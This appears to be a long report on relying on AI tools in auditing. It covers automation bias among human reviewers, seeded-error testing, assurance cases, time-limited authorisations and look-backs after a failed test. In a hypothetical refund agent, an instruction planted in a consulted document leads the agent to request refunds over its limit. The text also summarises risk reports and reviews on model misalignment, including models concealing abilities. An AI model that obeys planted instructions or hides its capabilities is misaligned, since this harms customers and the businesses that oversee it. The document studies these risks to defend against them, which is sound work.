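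In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
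|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of the bias. The study compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions, but not unaided readings, so nobody knows how many of those 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures to clinical practice, because the system was simulated and its error rate was high.

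An experiment in pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a much smaller effect. Experts made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and right advice led them to correct a mistake in 29. The 560 include cases where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher in cases where the expert could have been misled. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

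Training people to be critical of a language model's fluent advice may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. That average includes the three cases with correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

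A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 doctors using ChatGPT-5.1, whose output again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light can only help when the other models detect the error, so a firm that copied it would need to check that those models don't miss the same errors as its own tool.

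Experience seems to protect people from following wrong AI output, though not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. That study had only nine readers, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study did follow wrong suggestions. Still, an audit firm that assigns the checking to its most junior staff is probably choosing the people most likely to agree with the tool.

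### Trading testing against review

The FRC lets audit firms trade testing off against human review of a tool's output. Lighter review may be appropriate if a tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it. The firm should review more if testers often see deficiencies or if it is unclear how staff will use the tool. For instance, when auditors write their own prompts, central testing covers less of what the tool will do.

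The FRC's contract-review example involves little human review. Auditors check whether the overall result fits what they know about the client, but not how the tool classified each contract, so the FRC treats performance in testing as a good proxy for performance in use. In its board-minutes example, the firm considers building a more elaborate tool that might need less review, but doubts that current models would be consistent enough and decides that having auditors read the minutes is more efficient.

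When the tolerance is fixed, reviewers need to catch a larger share of a tool's misses as its miss rate rises. To keep the final miss rate within 5%, they need to catch a third of the misses if the tool misses 7.5%, half if it misses 10%, and two-thirds if it misses 15%.

Those targets are demanding. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, and the juniors' task contains only false negatives. Reviewers who catch 44% of a tool's misses can bring it within the tolerance only if it misses less than about 9% on its own.

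### Whether reviewers stop looking as the system improves

As a tool improves, its reviewers find fewer errors, and people who rarely find any may stop looking. If so, review would weaken just as strong test results seemed to justify relying on the tool.

Reviewers who skip checks are not necessarily lazy. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking a whole draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking every draft then saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI system becomes more accurate.

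The experimental evidence comes mostly from visual search, where people look for rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 1%. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) collected 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They explain that people mostly keep their ability to tell targets from other objects but demand more evidence before they report one. Trained radiologists and airport officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

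But the effect may be weaker for juniors who check contracts than for people who look for knives. In some recent experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, it appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, and juniors seldom learn that. The most direct test in *Counting the Bandages* used an AI reviewer, not people. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts had errors, although 30% did, it looked up about seven fewer items per draft than when they told it the truth. The objection is therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, but a firm can learn its size only by measuring its own reviewers.

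Even if the objection is entirely right, a better tool is usually worth having. Juniors who check only the contracts the tool has cleared can't raise the miss rate above the tool's own. A tool that misses 3% therefore leaves at most 3% missed, even if the juniors catch nothing, while a tool that misses 7.5% leaves 4% missed when juniors find 14 of 30 misses.

A decline in reviewers' skill becomes dangerous when a good tool gets worse. Suppose an update raises the tool's miss rate from 3% to 15%, or 60 contracts a month. Juniors who still find 14 in 30 of the tool's misses let 32 through, while juniors who now find only 5 in 30 let 50 through and are slower to notice that anything has changed. A firm that relies on its reviewers to catch a bad update has to test them while the tool is working well.

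### Planted threats at airports

Airports have an extreme form of this problem, since a screener may never see a real bomb. Many use *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag during normal work. The screener responds as usual and then immediately learns that the threat was fictional. The system records each screener's hit rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

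Riz à Porta and colleagues studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the planted images, though that figure may overstate the screeners' ability. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that passed through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners as high as 95%. The two figures come from different tests, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a hit rate on planted images as a hit rate on real ones.

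Planting also changes the performance it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback, made the students better at finding the real ones, and false alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the added displays contained it. So if an audit firm plants only returns clauses, its juniors may get better at finding those but not anything else.

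Planting test cases may not be the best way to counter inattention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that in simulated screening, planted cases did no better than having two people read every image.

### A seeded-error programme for the contract tool

A test of reviewers has to use planted clauses that the tool misses, because the juniors' job is to catch those. The tester copies clauses that the tool missed in real contracts, plants them as in a test of the tool, and keeps only the contracts that the tool clears. If the planted clauses were no harder to detect than average, a tool that misses 7.5% of them would clear only about 20 of every 270 contracts.

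Planting 20 errors a month is a reasonable start. Suppose the juniors find 28 of the 60 planted in a quarter, or 47%. The one-sided 95% lower limit is about 36%, so if the tool's own miss rate is 7.5%, the combined miss rate is at most 4.8%. If the firm had planted only 20 and the juniors had found 9, the lower limit would be 26% and the combined miss rate could be as high as 5.6%. The tool's 7.5% is also an estimate, and if its upper limit were 9%, even 60 planted errors would not be enough.

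Sixty seeds a quarter give little evidence about any one person. If four juniors share them equally, someone who finds 47% on average will find four or fewer of their 15 in about one quarter out of every eleven. The firm should judge the team each quarter and individuals over a year or more.

Staff should know that the programme exists but not which contracts are seeded. As in tests of the tool, seeded contracts should arrive looking like normal work, with plausible clients and irregular dates. The tester scatters them among all the cleared contracts in the same way as the tool's real misses. If no junior opens a seeded contract, it counts as a miss, as a real one would. Somebody outside the review team should keep the key, since for important decisions Srivastava gives no credit to a team that measures its own oversight.

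**What to measure.** Srivastava's list of measures translates to the contract tool roughly as follows.

| Measure | How the firm gets it | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of planted clauses that juniors report and someone then acts on | Lower limit below one third |
| False overrides | Share of confirmed clean contracts that juniors report as relevant | Seniors spend hours rereading clean contracts |
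| Time | Minutes per contract, and hours from report to action | Very fast checks that approve almost everything |
| Power to stop | Whether a report holds up the revenue work until a senior auditor has looked | The work goes ahead anyway |

The detection measure includes acting on the report because people can notice an error without correcting it. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with a planted error but rarely revised their own ratings.

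A planted clause left in the files could lead an auditor to challenge revenue over a right of return that doesn't exist. When a junior reports a contract with a planted clause, the software should reveal that the clause was planted, as airport screening software does, and restore the original contract. At the end of each day, the tester removes any planted clauses that nobody found. Before anyone uses the month's results, a second person checks that the number removed equals the number planted. The firm also leaves planted clauses out of its count of real misses.

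The programme has to keep running because the juniors are scored while the seeds give them more clauses to find, and their score may fall once the planting stops. If the tool misses 30 real contracts a month, 20 seeds raise the number of clauses to find by two-thirds, and if it misses 12, they nearly triple that number.

### Rejecting correct output

Reviewers can also distrust a system that is right, and auditors have shown some tendency to do so. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's complex estimate. The auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois's business school, describes research in which auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted high-quality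 AI-based advice. False alarms are another common cause of distrust, because people learn to ignore a system that often raises them.

For the contract tool, this kind of error is as serious as over-reliance. Suppose the tool misses 12 of 400 relevant contracts and correctly flags the rest, but auditors wrongly dismiss 3% of the correct flags. That adds about 12 misses and raises the miss rate from 3% to 5.9%, which puts the configured system outside the tolerance even though the tool alone is within it. The firm should therefore put some contracts with confirmed clauses among the flagged ones and count how many the auditors dismiss.

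Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both errors at once. In their study, 46 doctors answered skin-disease questions alone, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Two rates describe how they used it:

- Where the doctor was wrong and the system right, the doctor switched in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%).
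- Where the doctor was right and the system wrong, the doctor held firm in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

With ideal reliance, both rates would be 100%. Always following the system gives rates of 100% and 0%, and always ignoring it gives the reverse. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. In this study, it rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, even though doctors who had the correct answer gave it up about a third of the time when the system gave a wrong one.

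When doctors thought that a source supported the system's answer, they accepted correct advice more often (76.9% of cases, against 34.0% otherwise) but resisted wrong advice less often (8 of 23 cases, against 23 of 25). The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so this doesn't prove that the sources caused the difference. Still, sources could have this effect in contract review. If a tool clears a contract and quotes "all sales are final", the junior may agree because the passage is genuine and miss the exception in an annex.

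A tester can measure both rates only if people answer before they see the system's output. Otherwise, the tester can't tell who was misled. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, for example, counted radiology residents as biased whenever their answer matched a wrong suggestion, although some might have made the same mistake alone. The audit firm can run this exercise a few times a year on old contracts. But *Trusting the Tool* notes that deciding first also reduces over-reliance, so the juniors will probably do better in the exercise than in their daily work, where they see the tool's verdict before they open the file.

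## Deciding whether reliance is justified on a given date

By the end of a quarter, the audit firm may have test results for every entry in its limitation register, several months of monitoring, and a count of the planted clauses its reviewers caught. Some results will be good, some bad, and some based on too few cases to judge. Someone still has to decide whether auditors may leave unflagged contracts unread tomorrow, and may have to explain that decision to an inspector a year later.

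### Setting out the argument and its doubts

An assurance case helps because it shows which conclusion each piece of evidence supports. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy of steps. Each step establishes a claim from smaller claims or directly from evidence, up to the one claim on which the decision depends. For the contract tool, the top claim is that the configured system misses at most 5% of the relevant contracts this month. It follows from three smaller claims:

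- The system misses at most 5% of contracts like those in the latest test.
- This month's contracts are like those in the test.
- The system is still the one that the firm tested.

The test score is evidence only for the first of these, so a firm that files only the score has assumed the other two.

Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to be indefeasible, meaning roughly that no credible doubt would overturn it, and they want people to test this by arguing against it. The firm should therefore write down what could defeat each claim. The auditors who labelled the test contracts may have missed some clauses, a new client may have sent in a paper archive, or the supplier may have replaced the model. The firm can answer a doubt with more evidence, such as a count of this month's scans, or narrow the claim, for example by excluding scans. If it can do neither, the doubt stays on the record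 for whoever makes the decision.

Small doubts about individual claims add up, just as the risk of a false pass grows over several tests. If the firm is 95% sure of each of the three claims, it may be only 85% sure of the top claim, which depends on all three.

### Turning evidence into an authorisation

Srivastava proposes rules for getting from such a case to a decision. They keep the test result, the assessment of each claim and the decision in separate records, so that a good score can't turn into permission without anyone having granted it. Each claim has one of four statuses:

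- *Supported*: there is adequate evidence for the stated versions, conditions and period. If the claim is about a rate, somebody must have fixed the tolerance before the test, and the upper confidence limit must be no higher than the tolerance.
- *Refuted*: the evidence shows a violation.
- *Unresolved*: the evidence is too thin, too narrow or not independent enough to settle the matter.
- *Not applicable*: somebody has recorded a reason why the claim doesn't matter here.

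Unresolved never counts as safe. Without that rule, people would tend to treat a claim that nobody has disproved as one that has passed.

The decision can be to deploy the system, restrict it to stated conditions, escalate to someone with more authority, fix a problem and retest, or stop. Deploying or restricting the system requires an authorisation with a named authoriser, a date, an expiry date, and a list of the events that would cancel it early and the monitoring that would detect them.

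An authorisation can't outlast the evidence it depends on. If the firm's test of the tool is valid until March and its test of the reviewers until January, the authorisation ends in January. Srivastava also suggests maximum terms of 90 days to a year, depending on the possible harm. Managers can make exceptions, such as running a system on an unresolved claim, but each exception needs a reason, an approver and its own expiry date, and it doesn't change the status of any claim.

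The rules are stricter if a failure could do severe or irreversible harm. Nobody may choose full deployment while a claim about that harm is unresolved. Some of the evidence must come from outside the team that built or runs the system, and the approver can't be the person in charge of the evaluation or of the business that uses the system.

### The refund agent

Srivastava describes a hypothetical customer-service agent that answers questions and can issue refunds up to a limit. A document it consults may contain a planted instruction to pay out more. The agent could then write a good reply to the customer while ordering an oversized refund. A test that scored only its replies would not detect this.

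In the first test, 3 of 20 planted notes led the agent to request a refund over the limit. This refuted the claim that a note can't override the refund policy, because that claim allows no exceptions. The testers then forced 25 over-limit requests to see whether any money would go out. None did, but the claim that the system blocks such payments remained unresolved, because the 95% interval for the failure rate went up to 13.7%, above the tolerated 10%. Nobody had tested how quickly staff would notice a failure.

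The developers then added a check on the server that rejects over-limit refunds whatever the model requests, and a reviewer from outside their team forced 60 more requests. Again no money went out. The upper end of the interval was now 6.0%, below the 10% tolerance, so the claim was supported. The first test also had no failures, but it had too few trials to support the claim. With the two-sided interval that Srivastava uses, 36 trials without a failure would have been enough.

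The company still can't fully deploy the agent because it has no evidence from realistic operation about another claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed. It decides instead to run a restricted pilot on 5% of customer requests for 30 days. Srivastava stresses that the 5% only limits how many people a failure could affect. The pilot is justified by the server check and a similar check that stops the agent from showing one customer another's data. The planted notes still fool the agent, but the server check stops it from moving money as a result.

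No number of clean trials can prove that something never happens, so the company will need other evidence for the remaining claim, such as an inspection of the server's code.

Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether these rules improve decisions, and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. One is that the rules would block decisions that experts consider unsupported without blocking many they consider sound. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Comparing an upper limit with a tolerance is ordinary statistics and doesn't depend on the rest of the proposal. It is less certain that managers will decide differently because a form is marked "unresolved".

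### What a clean operating record adds

If the pilot runs for a month without an unauthorised refund, how much this should count depends on how rare failures need to be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that nobody could establish the very low failure rates required of aircraft and similar systems by watching complex software run. They gave data from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054, less than a fourfold increase for nearly twelve times as much testing.

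Their explanation is that the faults that cause the most failures usually show up first, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A bad repair may also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so engineers can be confident in a repair only after the software has run for a long time without failing again.

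*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) estimates that all the aircraft of one type make 100 million to a billion flights in total, though there might be only 1,000 test flights before certification. At first, regulators need only enough confidence to justify the first six months of flights, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record helps to justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

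Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked this idea out mathematically for self-driving cars. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), their method links each stage of a rollout to a lower limit on the chance of running without failure for a stated future period. The company keeps the risk small at first and relies on the system more as its record grows.

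The same kind of calculation works for the refund agent's server check. Suppose that engineers have inspected the code and, before the pilot, are 90% sure it has no fault that could let an over-limit refund through. If it does have a fault, it fails on each over-limit request with some unknown probability *q*. Assume also that the requests are independent and keep coming from the same mix, that nobody changes the software, and that somebody would notice any failure. After *n* requests without a failure, the chance that the next *n* are also free of failures is

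[0.9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)²ⁿ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

The denominator is the chance that the first *n* requests pass without a failure, and the numerator is the chance that all 2*n* do. Since nobody knows *q*, the engineers use the value that gives the lowest result. For 1,000 requests, that is about one failure in 1,400. A fault with this failure rate has a nearly even chance of causing no failures in the first 1,000 requests and is also quite likely to cause one in the next 1,000. The formula then gives 0.924/0.949, or 97.4%. A proof by Strigini and Povyakalo supports considering only one possible value of *q*. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites it as showing that, in a problem of this kind, the most pessimistic beliefs put all their weight on just two failure rates.

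If the next 1,000 requests also pass, the company has a record of 2,000 and can be at least 97.4% sure that the next 2,000 will pass. It could therefore double the size of the pilot at each stage. If it tried to jump from 1,000 requests to the next 10,000, the figure would fall to 92.7%.

Much of this confidence comes from the inspection rather than the pilot. If the engineers were only 50% sure of the code, confidence in the next 1,000 requests would be 83%. With no inspection, it would be about 50%, as for any system judged only by its record. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that even 50% can be dangerously optimistic, because it assumes every failure rate is equally likely, which nobody knows to be true.

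The argument therefore suits a short piece of conventional code much better than a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby say AI systems may not be eligible for it, because the usual methods for gaining confidence in a design don't work on them. The contract tool isn't eligible, because it is known to miss some clauses.

A clean record also justifies reliance only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Most of the contracts that the contract tool clears go unread, so three years without a complaint wouldn't be a clean record. The firm can count a month as clean only to the extent that auditors looked for misses.

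The requests must also be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculates how much confidence a run of clean tests supports if the tests may be related. As the run grows, the most cautious answer at first rises almost as fast as in the standard calculation, then levels off and eventually falls towards zero. More clean tests can therefore reduce confidence, because testers would also see a very long clean run if they kept repeating the same easy case.

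Finally, a record loses value when the setting changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which assessors start 80% confident in a self-driving system and fairly sure that the new setting is no harder than the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, their confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%, and further driving there would add very little.

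### When a conclusion depends on a condition

AI developers now write assurance cases about much larger risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the period up to 15 July, deals partly with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It makes its case in eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. It also lists doubts, including that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

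In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

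The risk from a model can be low for three reasons: it can't cause a catastrophe, it wouldn't try to, or somebody would stop it. METR's conclusion depends mostly on the first. If the next model is much more capable, that reason may no longer hold, and Anthropic would need better evidence for the other two than METR found. Even if no test had failed and the August report was still right about July's models, it would no longer justify relying on the new one.

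In 2025, METR had already agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, was very low, partly because its capabilities were limited. Two reviews have therefore relied on limited capabilities while models were improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to tell whether they are still limited. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

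In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when a key one fails. They warn that some findings may become misleading within days or weeks. Automatic lapse is practical only if somebody can measure whether the assumption still holds. The audit firm's tool reads scans badly, so the firm can write a maximum share of scans into the authorisation and count them every month. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a capability threshold, which is much harder to measure.

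### The contract tool on 30 November 2026

Suppose the audit firm finishes a test round in late November and has to decide whether to rely on the tool in December. The auditors already read all scanned contracts and all contracts with annexes themselves. The firm set its tolerances in advance and uses two-sided 95% intervals, as in the refund example. A clause counts as missed if the tool doesn't flag the contract or if an auditor wrongly dismisses the flag.

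| Claim | Evidence | Status | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses at most 4% of relevant contracts that are digital and have no annex | 2 misses in 208 random contracts; upper limit 3.4% | Supported | 28 February |
| Misses at most 10% when an amendment reverses an earlier clause | 6 misses in 150; upper limit 8.5% | Supported | 28 February |
| Misses at most 10% when a clause is split between contract and annex | 3 misses in 50; upper limit 16.5% | Unresolved | – |
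| Misses at most 8% of relevant scans | 20 misses in 100; lower limit 12.7% | Refuted | – |
| Auditors who read scans and annexes themselves miss at most 6% | 0 misses in 60 planted clauses; upper limit just under 6% | Supported | 31 January |
| The accounting rules are the same as in the test | Review by the revenue specialist; a new rule starts on 1 January | Supported | 31 December |

The first and fifth rows support the overall claim. In a normal month, 260 of the 400 relevant contracts are digital and have no annex, and the auditors read the other 140 themselves. If both miss rates are at their upper limits, about 9 of the 260 and 8 of the 140 go unnoticed. The total of 17 is 4.3% of the 400, within the 5% tolerance. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the firm can be 95% confident in the total, provided planted clauses are as hard for the auditors to find as real ones.

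The annex row is unresolved because 50 cases are too few. At the observed miss rate of 6%, the firm would need about 220, which it can create by planting clauses. Until it has tested them, it has to treat annexes as it treats scans. An audit opinion is hard to take back once investors have acted on it, so Srivastava's rules don't allow full deployment while a claim about missed clauses is unresolved.

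The firm therefore restricts the tool. The partner in charge of audit methods, who neither ran the tests nor manages the teams that use the tool, signs this authorisation:

- **Use:** the tool may clear digital contracts without annexes, for clauses that affect the timing of revenue only.
- **Safeguard:** auditors read every scan and every contract with an annex. The intake software sends these contracts to them without asking the language model.
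- **Expiry:** 31 December 2026.
- **Earlier end:** the authorisation lapses if the supplier changes the model, if the daily run of test contracts raises an alarm, or if scans and annexes together exceed 60% of relevant contracts.

The 60% figure comes from the same sum. The evidence about the auditors' reading is weaker than that about the tool, so the upper limit for the whole system rises as the auditors read more of the contracts. It passes 5% when they read about 62% of them.

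If relevant clauses are as common among scans and annexes as elsewhere, the auditors have to read about 3,500 contracts a month. The tool still saves them from reading most of the other 6,500.

The authorisation expires when the accounting rule changes on 1 January, although most of the other evidence is valid for longer. Before then, the firm has to relabel its test contracts under the new rule, run the tool on them again and have someone sign a new authorisation. Otherwise the auditors will have to start the year by reading all 10,000 contracts themselves.

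## Stopping use after a failed test and re-examining earlier decisions

An authorisation can also end early because the tool fails a test. Suppose that in a later year the contract tool again handles all 10,000 contracts a month, and the firm tests it every quarter on 208 relevant contracts, allowing 5 misses. It passes at the end of June with 4 misses and fails at the end of September with 23, or 11%. The firm has to decide what to do with October's contracts and with the 30,000 the tool has processed since June.

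A sensible order of action is:

1. Confirm the failure by checking that the testers ran the right version on intact files and that the answer key is correct.
2. Restrict the tool or suspend it.
3. Switch to a fallback, such as auditors reading the contracts themselves.
4. Find the cause.
5. Repair it.
6. Retest the repaired tool on fresh cases.
7. Have a named person sign a new authorisation.

The firm should take at most a day or two to confirm a failed test, because at an 11% miss rate the tool misses about two relevant contracts every working day. If confirming the failure will take longer, the firm should suspend the tool first and check afterwards.

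The size of the failure matters too. With 6 misses, one more than allowed, the observed miss rate would be only 2.9%, and the claim would be unresolved. The firm could then label more contracts while auditors read the riskiest ones. With 23 misses, even the lower bound on the miss rate is about 7%, so the claim is refuted.

### Repeating a test until it passes

Passing a repeat test is weak evidence that the first failure was a false alarm. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* warns laboratory staff not to retest the same vial when a control sample fails, because the second result will probably be within the limits. Surveys described in *Internal quality control* found that 59% of laboratories in 2021 used a rule that rejects a control result more than two standard deviations from its expected value. A sound machine fails that rule about 5% of the time, and a machine whose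 results have shifted by one standard deviation fails it only 16% of the time, so a repeat would clear this faulty machine 84% of the time.

Staff should open a fresh vial instead. If the fresh vial also fails, they treat the fault as real, and if it gives normal values, they conclude that the old vial had spoiled. A single fresh vial can still miss a small shift, for the same reason that a repeat can. The audit firm's equivalent of a spoiled vial is a corrupted file or an error in the answer key.

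A tool that misses exactly 5% of relevant contracts has about a 5% chance of passing the firm's test. If the firm keeps retesting it on new contracts until it passes, that chance rises to 23% within five attempts and to just over half within fourteen, so a pass obtained this way is weak evidence that the tool is good enough to rely on.

Yet a firm can have a good reason to test again, because a tool that misses only 3% fails this test 59% of the time. The firm should plan the second test before running the first. If it allows itself two attempts and limits the risk of passing a bad tool to 2.5% on each, the total risk stays within 5%. For a test that allows no misses, this raises the number of cases from 59 to 72 per attempt. The firm should record every attempt, including failures, in the limitation register.

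### Why a repair is a new claim

When the September result comes in, nobody knows why the tool is missing clauses, so the firm suspends it altogether. The auditors sort the 23 misses and find that 19 are clauses in annexes that clients sent as separate files. The firm keeps a copy of the text that the model received, and in all 19 cases the annex is missing from it because the intake software has been dropping those files.

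The firm can test this explanation. If it is right, the tool should find most of the 19 clauses once the missing annexes are restored, and it should start missing clauses it used to find if other annexes are removed. Without this check, the firm could easily mistake a lucky pass for a successful repair. If a tool with a true miss rate of 3% fails a test and someone then makes a change to the prompt that has no effect, the tool still has a 41% chance of passing the next test.

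The repaired tool is a different configured system, so the firm has a new claim to test. It can't test that claim on the 23 missed contracts, because the engineers used them to make the repair. Those contracts are worth keeping as a check after every future update, but the retest needs 208 fresh relevant contracts. Only about 21 of those will have clauses in annexes, too few to check the 10% tolerance for that limit, so the testers also plant about 170 clauses in separately filed annexes.

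Going back to the old intake software may be cheaper than repairing the new software. The firm could then argue that the June result still applied if it could show that everything else was the same as in June, but with a hosted model it usually can't.

In the meantime, the firm may want to use the tool on contracts that arrive as a single file. The tool missed 4 of 187 relevant contracts outside the annex group, which gives an upper limit of about 4.8% on the miss rate. But the auditors defined that group after seeing where the misses were, which makes the figure look better than it should. They should test a fresh sample of such contracts before the firm uses the tool on them.

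### Control samples before and after a batch

A failed test shows that the fault exists now, but not when it began. The fault may have affected any decision made since the last passed test, so the firm has to re-examine all of those decisions in a *look-back*.

Laboratories can limit the harm from a fault by running one control before a batch of patients' samples and another after it, and releasing the results if both are correct. If the second control is wrong, the fault may have begun anywhere in the batch, so all of the batch's results are in doubt. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* quotes the 2012 edition of the international standard ISO 15189, which says what a laboratory must do when a failed control suggests clinically significant errors. The laboratory must reject the results, correct the fault, verify that the method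 works again and then re-examine the samples. It must also evaluate the results of all samples examined since the last successful control. The recommendations add that a laboratory should already have studied how such a failure could affect patients' results.

Forensic testing uses the same arrangement. Police breath-alcohol machines commonly measure a gas of known alcohol content before and after the suspect's breath, and if the second check is out of range, the police can't rely on the suspect's reading.

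Staff also need to be able to find the samples again easily. *Laboratory management for large‐scale population screening for SARS‐CoV‐2* describes a mass COVID testing laboratory that put three racks of samples in one bag with their original record. If the control for those racks failed, staff retested all three. If a single sample looked positive, they retested it along with its neighbours above, below, left and right.

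Many laboratories leave wider gaps between controls. In the 2017 survey, 49% said they ran controls once a day, and only 13% said they ran them at the beginning and end of the working day. Even when two consecutive controls pass, results between them may be wrong. If the contract tool's supplier installed a bad update in July and withdrew it in August, the June and September tests could both pass, and only monitoring between them could reveal what the tool had missed.

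### Narrowing down 30,000 contracts

The auditors have already read about 1,300 of the 30,000 contracts because the tool flagged them. Nobody has opened the other roughly 28,700. On average, a fault found by a quarterly test began halfway through the quarter, but the firm can identify which contracts to reread only from its records, not from that average.

The version log shows that someone updated the intake software on 12 August. The stored text supports that date, since about 2 contracts per working day mentioned an annex missing from the text until then, and about 50 did from then on. The daily run of 30 test contracts did not detect the fault because none of them has a separate annex. Even without the log, the firm could have dated the fault to within a week or so from the tool's flags, because correct flags on contracts with separate annexes fell from about nine a week to one, though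 the total number of flags barely changed.

The firm can now divide the contracts into groups:

| Contracts since the June test | Number | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 1,300 | None, since auditors have read them |
| Annex missing from the stored text since 12 August | 1,750 | Auditors read every one |
| Other cleared contracts since 12 August | 13,700 | Auditors read a random 500 |
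| Cleared before 12 August | 13,250 | Auditors read a random 500 |

The two random samples check the assumption that there was only one fault. A sample of 500 would very probably reveal a miss rate of 15% in either group, but a smaller fault could go undetected. At a 6% miss rate, there is more than a one-in-four chance that the sample would contain no misses. If the samples contain several misses that the annexes don't explain, the firm has to treat the whole quarter as doubtful again.

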